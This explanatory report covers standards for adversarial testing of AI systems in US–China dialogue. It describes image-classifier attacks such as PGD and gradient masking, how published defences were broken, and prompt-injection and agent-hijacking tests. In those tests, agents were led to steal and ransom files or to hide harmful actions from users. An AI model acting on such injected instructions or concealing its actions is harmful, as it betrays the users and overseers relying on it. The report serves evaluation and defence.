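# Technical standards for adversarial testing of AI systems in US–China dialogue on reliability and robustness

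## What adversarial testing, robustness and technical standards are

Adversarial testing is the practice of deliberately searching for inputs that make an artificial intelligence (AI) system fail. It shows how the system behaves under attack, which ordinary use reveals slowly or not at all. A technical standard is a document published by a recognised body that sets out requirements or methods, so that people who have never met can do the same thing in the same way. The two subjects are now linked in relations between the United States and China. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

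In such an exchange, a government could share a collection of attacks, its results for a particular model, the score at which it would want a company to delay a release, or a description of its test method. Attacks become less useful once developers have seen them, and results can embarrass a company or help a criminal. The method is probably the easiest to share, and the other items are not much use without it, because a score is hard to interpret without knowing how the testers got it. A common method would also let each side repeat the other's test and check the result, which is especially important when the two sides are rivals.

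*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the two countries discuss standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing. People often use "reliability" and "robustness" interchangeably.

### Reliability and robustness

The usual American definitions of reliability and robustness come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, which published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and is now revising it. Under *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of that framework, an item is reliable if it does what is required of it "without failure" over a given period and in given conditions. A system is robust if its performance holds up "under a variety of circumstances". NIST took both definitions from a document of the international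 standards bodies ISO and IEC. China and the United States are members of both bodies, so neither has to regard the wording as foreign.

Suppose the maker of a driver-assistance camera tests it on 3,000 speed-limit signs on ordinary roads, and it reads every one correctly. By a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), the maker can be about 95% confident that the error rate on such signs is below 0.1%. That is decent evidence of reliability, but the camera could still read 30 as 80 if someone put a strip of black tape on a sign. The test could not have revealed this error because none of the 3,000 signs had tape on them, and testing another 30,000 ordinary signs would not help much.

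A reliability test estimates a system's average failure rate on the inputs it normally receives. A test of robustness against an attacker checks the worst case, which is whether any input within the attacker's reach makes the system fail. Attackers don't choose inputs at random, so a failure that occurs once in ten million ordinary inputs can occur every time for someone who knows how to trigger it. Establishing robustness against attack therefore requires a deliberate search for such failures, however much ordinary testing has been done.

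NIST's definition of robustness does not mention an attacker, and NIST lists adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause an error) separately, as a security concern. Siddiqui and colleagues use "robustness" more broadly and count adversarial inputs among the unusual circumstances that a robust system should handle. They compared 44 policy and company documents from the US and China. A Chinese ministry and a think tank linked to it described reliability much as NIST does, but the researchers could not tell whether Chinese sources share NIST's exact definition of robustness. A negotiator who proposes "robustness testing" would do well to specify whether the tests involve an attacker.

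### How an adversarial test works

Siddiqui and colleagues treat "adversarial testing" and "red teaming" as synonyms. Many specialists reserve "red teaming" for adversarial testing in which a team of people plays the attacker, using their own ingenuity as well as software. Running a program that tries a million small changes to a photograph is adversarial testing, but few people would call it red teaming.

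Before the search starts, testers need a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker can change. For example, a person who puts tape on a road sign to make cars speed can alter the sign but not the camera. He knows the make of the car but has never seen its software, and he has only an afternoon. If he had a laboratory and a copy of the software, the same camera might perform much worse against him. A claim that a system is robust is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the attacker.

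An attacker's methods depend largely on his access to the system. With black-box access, he sees only the inputs and outputs, like any customer of a chatbot. With white-box access, he also sees the internals, above all the parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training. He can use these to calculate which small change to an input would push the output furthest in the wrong direction, whereas a black-box attacker has to search by trial and error. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, so everyone has white-box access to it, including the other country's government.

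Two more terms, jailbreak and prompt injection, came into use with chatbots and other language models. A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and when the model reads them, it follows them instead of doing the user's task.

Any adversarial test, whether of a camera or a chatbot, has the same parts. The examples in the table are invented.

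| Part | What the testers must state | Sign-reading camera | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The exact system and version, and which safeguards are on | One camera model with one software release | One model behind the company's usual filters |
| Attacker's goal | The failure that counts as a success for the attacker | The camera reads 30 as 80 | The chatbot writes working malicious software |
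| Access | What the attacker can see and alter | Black-box: testers alter the sign and watch the dashboard | Black-box: testers type requests and read replies |
| Budget | Tries, time, money and computing power | Tape on at most 5% of the sign, 200 designs | 100 different requests, ten attempts at each |
| Scoring rule | How to decide whether an attempt worked | The wrong number appears in three of five passes | The software runs and does the harm |
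| Report | What readers need in order to repeat the test | Designs tried, lighting, distance, all results | Success by attempt and by request, and who judged |

The last three rows can change the result several-fold. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which has at least two meanings. Suppose that 50 of the chatbot testers' 1,000 attempts work, and that these successes cover 40 of the 100 requests tested. The testers can correctly report an attack success rate of 5% if they count attempts or 40% if they count requests.

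The number of attempts allowed has a similar effect. If each attempt at a request has an independent 1% chance of working, ten attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since testers learn from their failures and some requests may never work, but more attempts generally raise the chance of success. So an American laboratory that reports 10% and a Chinese one that reports 63% could have tested the same model with equal skill. Without an agreed number of attempts and an agreed counting rule, an official comparing the two reports would learn more about how the laboratories tested than about the model.

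A developer's choice of attacks can also make a system look more robust than it is. A company that adds a defence and then reruns last year's attacks will usually see their success rate fall, perhaps to nearly zero, but this shows only that the defence stops older attacks. An adaptive attack, which testers design to defeat a particular defence using their knowledge of it, is a harder test.

One successful attack proves that a system has a weakness. If every attack fails, even a good test shows only that the testers found no weakness with the access and budget they had. A report of "no successful attacks" is nearly worthless if it omits the budget, and a shared standard could help by requiring testers to state it.

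### Benchmarks, standards and laws

News reports tend to conflate benchmarks with other things that carry very different weight. For the camera, a benchmark might be 5,000 photographs of altered signs, with the correct answers and a scoring rule. It lets people compare cameras but does not set a passing score. It also becomes a weaker adversarial test once it is public, because makers can train their cameras on those photographs.

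A guideline is advice. It might recommend that makers test with altered signs and leave the details to them. NIST's framework is a guideline, and its *AI RMF Core* (2023) warns that the recommended actions "do not constitute a checklist". Two companies could follow the framework faithfully and run completely different tests.

A technical standard on the same subject might specify how much tape testers may use, how many designs they must try and what they must report. It could include a benchmark as part of the procedure. Companies have to follow the standard only if a law or a contract requires it. Conformity assessment means checking whether a particular camera meets the standard, and the maker, a customer or an independent laboratory can do it. A law could then ban the sale of cars whose cameras have not passed.

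In practice, a voluntary document can work much like a binding one. A Chinese example is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It is a technical document intended as groundwork for a later national standard, not a law. But its stated uses include giving the responsible government department a reference for judging how safe a service is, so a company that expects to be judged has a strong reason to comply.

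### Who writes standards, and who holds talks

In China, the state organises standards work through the Standardization Administration of China, which oversees technical committees. The cybersecurity committee, TC260, drafts many of the country's AI security standards. CSET lists Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud among the drafters of the generative AI document, along with universities, a state standards institute and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* describes delays of months before the full text of new standards appears, and until then testers abroad cannot align their tests with the methods in them.

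In the United States, private organisations write most technical standards, and companies supply much of the expertise. NIST publishes guidance and sends experts to standards committees, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the government. The international bodies ISO and IEC work through national members. At ISO, the Standardization Administration represents China, and the American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit, represents the United States. American and Chinese engineers can therefore already discuss draft standards there without a diplomatic agreement.

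Track I talks are official and held between governments, while Track II talks are unofficial and held between experts, who can speak more freely but cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf. One long-running Track II dialogue on AI pairs the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes meetings held in neutral countries and funded by two private foundations. The group held 14 rounds between October 2019 and June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

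Participants spent much of that time on vocabulary. Brookings (2025) reports that they found early on that they couldn't understand each other precisely without shared definitions. Each side therefore wrote its own parallel glossary. At a round in Munich in February 2025, the two teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each wrote its own definitions for nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that the point was "understanding why we define things differently".

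The American list, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), focuses on military and security matters. It has no entry for robustness, adversarial testing or red teaming. For "reliable", it uses a US Defense Department principle that testing should cover a system's safety, security and effectiveness within its defined uses. NIST defines the term differently, so even the American side uses more than one definition.

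After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said they both thought some minimum of AI safeguards was a good idea. Asked what that minimum was, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

### Safety, security and the word anquan

Translation causes some of the difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers mostly use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against deliberate harm. Ordinary reliability testing belongs more to safety and adversarial testing more to security, so the translator's choice of word may change which tests a sentence seems to require.

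Both "security" and "safety" are defensible choices in translating the TC260 document. Its Chinese authors used "security" in the English title they supplied. The translators at CSET used "safety" in the title and most of the text because they judged that the document was mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems and less about deliberate abuse.

English reports also translated a remark of Xi's at the Shenzhen meeting in two ways. In the Chinese account by Xinhua reporters 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, he called on the two countries to guard against AI's *anquan* risks and keep AI under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) translated these as "safety risks", while Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which credited Xinhua, used "security risks". An American official who read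 only one version might think of malfunctioning models or of hackers, depending on the translation.

*Anquan* can also cover political content, which neither English word normally does. CSET's translation of a draft Chinese standard on training data, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, notes that the term includes people's physical safety and the prevention of disinformation, but also the censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) accordingly urges caution towards Western observers who take Chinese statements about AI *anquan* as proof of shared concerns. One of those observers, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the term in Chinese policy documents has begun to include international worries, such as the fear that AI could threaten human survival.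 The two positions are compatible, since the term can take on this meaning and keep its older ones.

In a joint test, the problem would arise in the table's row for the attacker's goal. If the text said only that testers should look for *anquan* failures, a Chinese laboratory might count a reply that criticises the Party as a successful attack, and an American laboratory would not. The drafters could avoid this by listing the outputs that count as failures and saying whether an attacker is involved. The two sides could use the same budget, counting rule and form of report even if their lists differed, but they could compare scores only for failures that appear on both lists.

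## Image classifiers and the failure of weak tests

The road-sign camera contains an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to a category from a fixed list. Researchers have attacked and defended such programs for more than a decade, and they have made most of the mistakes that a testing standard would have to prevent. About thirty published defences looked effective in early tests, usually run by their designers, but then failed against better attacks.

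### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a neural network classified correctly and used an optimisation program to look for the smallest change that would produce a particular wrong answer. They always found one, on every network they studied, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. One network classified a whole set of altered photographs as ostriches. The researchers called these inputs adversarial examples.

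In tests on images of handwritten digits, with pixel brightness running from 0 to 1, changes of about 0.06 per pixel, chosen to cause errors, reduced the accuracy of two small networks to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, though larger, caused no errors in either network. Even with so much random noise that people could hardly read the digits, a classifier still got 51% of them right. Anyone who had tested with random noise alone would have rated these networks as very robust.

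Some of the altered digits also fooled other networks, including ones with a different design or different training data. The share that did so ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks. An attacker with only black-box access can therefore build a separate network, attack it, and try the results on the real target.

### Why random tests find nothing

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output if they all push it in the same direction. This is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and classifies by whether the total is above zero.

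Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each input by at most 0.1. The attacker can push the score down by lowering every input that has a positive weight and raising every input that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.001, for a total of 1.0. If a tester also changes every input by 0.1 but picks each direction by coin toss, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.03 (one standard deviation, or 0.001 times the square root of 1,000).

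Suppose a picture starts with a score of 0.5. A random change would have to be nearly 16 standard deviations from the average to alter the answer, which has a probability below one in 10⁵⁰. No feasible number of random tests would find the failure. The attacker succeeds every time, using little more than half of the allowed change. White-box access lets him read the signs of the weights directly. If he has only black-box access but can see the score, he can learn all the signs in about a thousand tries by nudging one input at a time.

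The gap also widens as pictures get larger, because the worst change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the typical random change grows only with the square root of that number. The worst change is 32 times as large as the typical random change in this example, and would be nearly 390 times as large for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels on the same assumptions.

Goodfellow and colleagues applied the idea to trained networks with the fast gradient sign method. The gradient gives, for each pixel, how much the network's error would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker brightens or darkens every pixel by the same small amount, whichever raises the error. A simple classifier that told 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% before this attack and 99% after it. Networks trained with random noise still misclassified between 86% and 90% of attacked digits,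 about the same as a normally trained network (89.4%), while a network trained on attacked digits misclassified 17.9%.

Researchers dispute whether linearity explains adversarial examples in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from a picture to its adversarial version crosses many linear regions, which contradicts the assumption that the network is roughly linear near the picture. The point about testing doesn't depend on this explanation, because Szegedy and colleagues measured the same gap between chosen and random changes in real networks.

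### The worst-case objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the worst case as a formula. For a picture x with the correct label y, it is

max L(x + δ, y), over all changes δ of size at most ε.

L is the loss, a number that rises as the classifier becomes more wrong. ε (epsilon) is the limit on how much the attacker may change the picture. Researchers usually measure a change either by the largest change to any single pixel value, written ℓ∞, or by the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, written ℓ2. A common ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, which lets each pixel value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier still gets right under the worst permitted change.

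For a large network, calculating that maximum exactly is generally impractical, so testers search for it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows:

1. Add a small random change to the picture, within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for every pixel.
3. Move each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel has gone further than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit. (This is the projection.)
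5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and see whether the classifier now gives a wrong answer. If it doesn't, start again from another random point.

Mądry and colleagues used PGD both for testing and for adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the altered pictures correctly. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten categories, with a limit of 8/255. The trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step fast gradient sign method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. The network and the limit were the same throughout, so the ten-point drop from the one-step attack to twenty-step PGD came entirely from the tester's effort.

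A score from PGD is therefore an upper bound, and a better search could lower it. To see how much lower it might go, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The search ended at nearly the same loss each time, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. That was a reasonable guess for networks like theirs, but it depended on the gradient being informative. Many later defences worked by making the gradient uninformative.

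### Defences that passed their designers' tests

Some researchers tried to detect and reject altered images rather than classify them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all ten. One detector caught 98.5% of altered digit images, but only when the attacker did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the attack at both the detector and the classifier, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger.

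Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, without exceeding the limits set in the original papers. The other two defences, both forms of adversarial training, held up to their claims.

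Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. PGD works like a walker who climbs a hill in fog by feeling the slope. If the slope becomes a staircase, the ground is flat wherever he stands and he stops climbing, although the hill is as high as before. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, did almost exactly this by converting each pixel's brightness into a row of on/off digits, so that a slight change in brightness usually altered nothing. When its designers attacked the network, it remained 50% accurate. Athalye and colleagues replaced the staircase with a smooth ramp when they calculated the gradient, kept the real defence everywhere else, and reduced accuracy to 0%. Combined with adversarial training, the defence fell from 80% accuracy to 30%, which was worse than adversarial training alone.

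Randomness can also mask gradients. Another defence resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it, and its designers wrote that attacking a larger set of random patterns would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to zero by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

Signs of gradient masking include a one-step attack that succeeds more often than a many-step one, a black-box attack that succeeds more often than a white-box one, and a random search that finds failures PGD misses. Another sign is an attack that still fails on some images when it may change them without limit, since the attacker could then replace any image with a grey square.

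By 2020, designers tested nearly every new defence with their own adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen such defences from three major conferences and circumvented them all. One of them, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, which makes the output jump unpredictably. Its paper reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues used an attack that estimated the slope at each step from 20,000 random points around the image, and it reduced accuracy to 0.16% after 100 steps.

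Other tests were weak for more mundane reasons. In one case, the designers' attack code left out a standard operation, taking the sign of the gradient, which made the attack much too weak. Another team seemed to Tramèr and colleagues to have done everything right, but its attack aimed at a slightly wrong target. A corrected version cut accuracy from 55% to 37% for one version of the defence and from 30% to 11% for the other.

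Tramèr and colleagues picked these thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the result does not prove that every defence of the period was bad. But they chose the defences before they knew the outcome and reported every case, and the designers of twelve of the thirteen confirmed the findings. The attacks needed no new techniques. The designers had access to the same tools and had often reused an attack that had broken somebody else's defence. They were also hoping not to find failures, which probably weakened their tests.

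### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, tried to remove the tester's discretion. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD, and a third looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it may work against defences that mask them. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. If one attack fools the classifier on pictures 1 to 30 out of 100 and another fools it on pictures 21 to 50, each alone would give an accuracy of 70%, but an attacker who uses both reduces it to 50%.

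*RobustBench* (2020) made AutoAttack the basis of a public leaderboard. It fixed the images, the distance measures and the limits on perturbation size (ε), and offered more than 80 of the tested networks through one software library so that anyone could repeat a result. Designers of defences could no longer choose an attack or an ε that suited them. Because designers can optimise against a fixed set of attacks, *RobustBench* also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. The leaderboard has separate columns for accuracy under AutoAttack and for the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved.

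AutoAttack has missed failures. Croce and Hein had used it to test four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. On two of the four, it only partly succeeded, while the hand-made attack succeeded completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that reject suspicious images, because it can't target the detector.

Scores have improved considerably since 2017. In an older copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard on Nicholas Carlini's website, *Initial Query*, the top two networks score 71.07% and 70.69% at 8/255, compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured with a weaker attack. A different network held first place by June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), so the record is presumably somewhat higher now. But a network that scores 71% still misclassifies nearly three in ten pictures under attack, in a task with only ten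 categories. Progress may also have slowed. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared 98 networks from this leaderboard in July 2026, and the newest dated from 2024.

Small departures from the procedure can matter at the top of such a table. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out one of the four attacks and used a quarter of the test pictures, and its scores were about half a point higher than the official ones. That difference is larger than the 0.38 points between the top two networks in the older copy.

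A larger problem is that a network's score at one perturbation limit is a poor guide to its score at others. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), two training methods had fairly similar accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255, 47% and 40%, but at 16/255 the first had 22% and the second had zero. Scores also depend on the distance measure. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from the leaderboard under several distance measures and found an average gap of 23.5 points between the usual score and the worst case.

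*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which attacks newer models that handle both text and images, concludes that no current defence combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and scalability. Adversarial training has withstood attacks best, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images, becomes harder to apply as models grow and generalises poorly to other kinds of attack.

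### Certified robustness

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the answer. Randomised smoothing is one way to get such a proof. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If an attacker alters the picture slightly, the noisy copies of the two versions still largely overlap, so the vote cannot shift far.

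How far depends on the noise. Cohen and colleagues used Gaussian noise, the familiar bell curve, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). With this kind of noise, the guaranteed distance is at least σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the size of the noise, p is the share of copies that receive the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.25 and p is 99%, the distance is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. Any change with an ℓ2 length below 0.58 leaves the answer as it was, however clever the attacker is and however long he searches. (Testers estimate p from a sample, so in practice the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.)

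The guarantee applies to one picture and one measure of distance. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) makes the distance function part of the definition of a smoothing guarantee. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. If the total change is limited to a length of 0.58, an attacker who changes all the numbers equally can change each by less than 3/255. The guarantee would therefore not cover the standard RobustBench test at 8/255. It also would not cover tape on a road sign, since turning a single pixel from white to black is a change of length about 1.7. More noise extends the guaranteed distance but makes the pictures harder to classify.

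*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* describes one method, the "Shadow Attack", that broke certified defences as well. Such an attack can succeed without contradicting the proof, because a change can exceed the certified distance and still escape a person's notice. ℓ2 length is only a rough guide to what people see.

### What a test standard must specify

A standard for image classifiers has to specify the distance measure, the maximum change allowed to an image under that measure, and the attacker's access. It should also require results at several limits and under more than one measure, because accuracy can collapse just beyond a single tested setting. Athalye and colleagues give an example of a complete claim, which states an accuracy, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 and full white-box access.

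A standard can cap the size of the change to a picture to define what the attacker can do, but capping the attacker's computing effort mostly makes the defence look stronger than it is. Athalye and colleagues point out that a network is not more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. A standard should therefore set a minimum number of steps and restarts, and have testers continue until further effort stops lowering the score. It should also require the checks for gradient masking and count a picture as robust only if every attack on it fails.

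Laboratories can compare scores from a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack, but a standard also needs other tests. Tramèr and colleagues explain why with an informal theorem: for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. They conclude that each defence needs adaptive attacks carefully designed by hand. A standard can't include an attack on a defence that doesn't exist yet, but it can specify who carries out the adaptive attack, what they receive (the parameters, the code and a full description of the defence) and the minimum time they have. Given the results of designers' own tests, someone other than the designers should carry out the attack.

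One drawback of adaptive attacks is that two laboratories will invent different ones and get different scores, which a standard is supposed to prevent. The problem is smaller when an attack succeeds, because the second laboratory can run the altered pictures through the same network and see within seconds whether they fool it. If the first laboratory reports that it found no successful attack, the second can check this only by searching again, and for that it needs a record of every attack the first one tried.

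## Testing language models and agents under attack

A tester can cap how far an attacker may change each pixel of an image, but language has no comparable limit. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, even though rewriting every word may leave it the same. Someone attacking a chatbot also has no reason to keep changes small, since nobody will compare the message with an original. A test standard can therefore limit an attacker's access, time and number of attempts much more easily than the wording.

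Failures are also harder to recognise in language models than in classifiers, whose answers can be checked against a correct label. If a chatbot responds to a request for malicious software with code, a person or a program has to judge whether the code would do any harm.

Companies increasingly use language models to run agents, which can take actions such as sending emails, running code or buying things. This makes prompt injection more dangerous. CAISI calls prompt injection against an agent "agent hijacking". Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that an agent generally receives its developer's trusted instructions and untrusted material, such as an incoming email, as one combined input.

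Testers have to state in the threat model which part of the input the attacker controls. The tester acts as the user in a jailbreak test, but as a stranger who controls perhaps one email or web page in a hijacking test.

### The agent-hijacking tests

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published its hijacking tests in January 2025. It used AgentDojo, a free framework from researchers at the Swiss university ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent comes across text containing instructions for a malicious task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes that task. CAISI tested agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic that had resisted AgentDojo's attacks better than most other models.

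The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI then organised a red-teaming exercise with its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The red team developed new attacks for this model on a random selection of the workspace tasks. It tested them on tasks it had held back, because an attack tuned to one set of tasks may work only on that set. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings, although the team had not designed them for those.

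CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in the framework's scenarios and adding more serious harms, such as stealing a user's files in bulk. The improved version, NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, is public, and Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* gives instructions for running the test on other models, so a laboratory in Beijing could repeat it.

CAISI also looked at five malicious tasks separately. The mildest was sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient, and the most severe was stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rate was far higher for some tasks and far lower for others. Because the average weights all five tasks equally, a developer could lower it considerably without making the worst outcome any less likely.

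### Repeated attempts

The same attack can fail once and succeed the next time, because a language model's output varies from run to run. When CAISI tried each of the five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

If every attempt has the same independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 2% chance and 100 attempts, that is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A developer could truthfully say that its agent resists 98% of attacks even though an attacker who can send 100 emails would probably succeed at least once.

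The formula does not fit CAISI's own result. If every attempt at every task had a 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 independent attempts would almost always succeed, and the average success rate would be close to 100% instead of 80%. Presumably some attacks nearly always worked and others almost never did, and repeating an attack that almost never works adds few successes.

A 2% average can hide the same difference. If each of 100 requests has a 2% chance of getting a harmful answer, a hundred attempts at each would get at least one harmful answer to about 87 of them. If instead two requests always get a harmful answer and the other 98 never do, the total would stay at two. Both models would score about 2% on a test with one attempt per request, so testers have to repeat each attack and publish the results task by task.

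Even when every attack in a test fails, repeated attempts may still pose a substantial risk. If testers make 300 attempts and none works, the rule of three used earlier for road signs lets them be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. At a 1% rate, as in the earlier example, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. To show with the same confidence that this chance is at most 1%, testers would need to show that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.01%, which would take about 30,000 attempts without a success.

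Even then, the bound would cover only the kinds of attack that the testers tried. The calculation assumes that they sampled their attempts at random from the attacks the claim covers, and nobody can sample that way from all the attacks people might invent. Three hundred failed attempts with old attacks would provide little evidence about a new one, as the jump from 11% to 81% suggests.

### Public competitions

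One way to find new attacks is to offer prizes for them. Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a competition of this kind in March and April 2025, with UK AISI and several AI developers as sponsors. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). They made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, without knowing which model was which. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

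Attacks delivered through documents and other outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The overall rate was 12.7%. This is higher than the 3.4% obtained by dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts, apparently because the organisers divided by user sessions, each of which can contain many attempts.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the target behaviours after one attack per behaviour, and most were close to 100% after ten. These figures apply to an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks, so a beginner would do worse.

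A later competition was harder because attackers had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, also leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from American companies and from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in China. Attackers succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

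The 0.5% figure is the share of attempts that succeeded. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. Across all the models, 8,648 attacks succeeded, or 3.2% of attempts. But participants could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if it looked promising, and 12.8% of submissions succeeded. A news report could accurately cite any of these figures.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their attack success rates as an upper bound because the attackers saw the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while real attackers would often have to guess. But more skilful attackers with the same information could have done better, so "upper bound" is too strong. Attacks that would have worked but that nobody submitted also counted as failures. The organisers switched off most models' extended reasoning, which many customers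 leave on.

The margins of error also look too narrow. For agents using ordinary software tools, the study reports a success rate of 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval like this is right only if the attempts are independent, but participants reused whatever worked, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence. The researchers found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across models and scenarios, and in four of the five families, a single person had contributed every attack. Without those four people, the results could have been noticeably different.

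Attacks that succeeded against strong models worked on weak ones much more often than the reverse. The 44 selected attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A laboratory that develops its attacks on a weak open-weight model and tests them on a stronger one could therefore wrongly conclude that the stronger model is nearly unbreakable.

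Successful attacks did not always work when repeated on the same model. Unlike with an image classifier, a second laboratory may therefore need many reruns to confirm a failure. A standard would have to specify the number of reruns and the share that must succeed.

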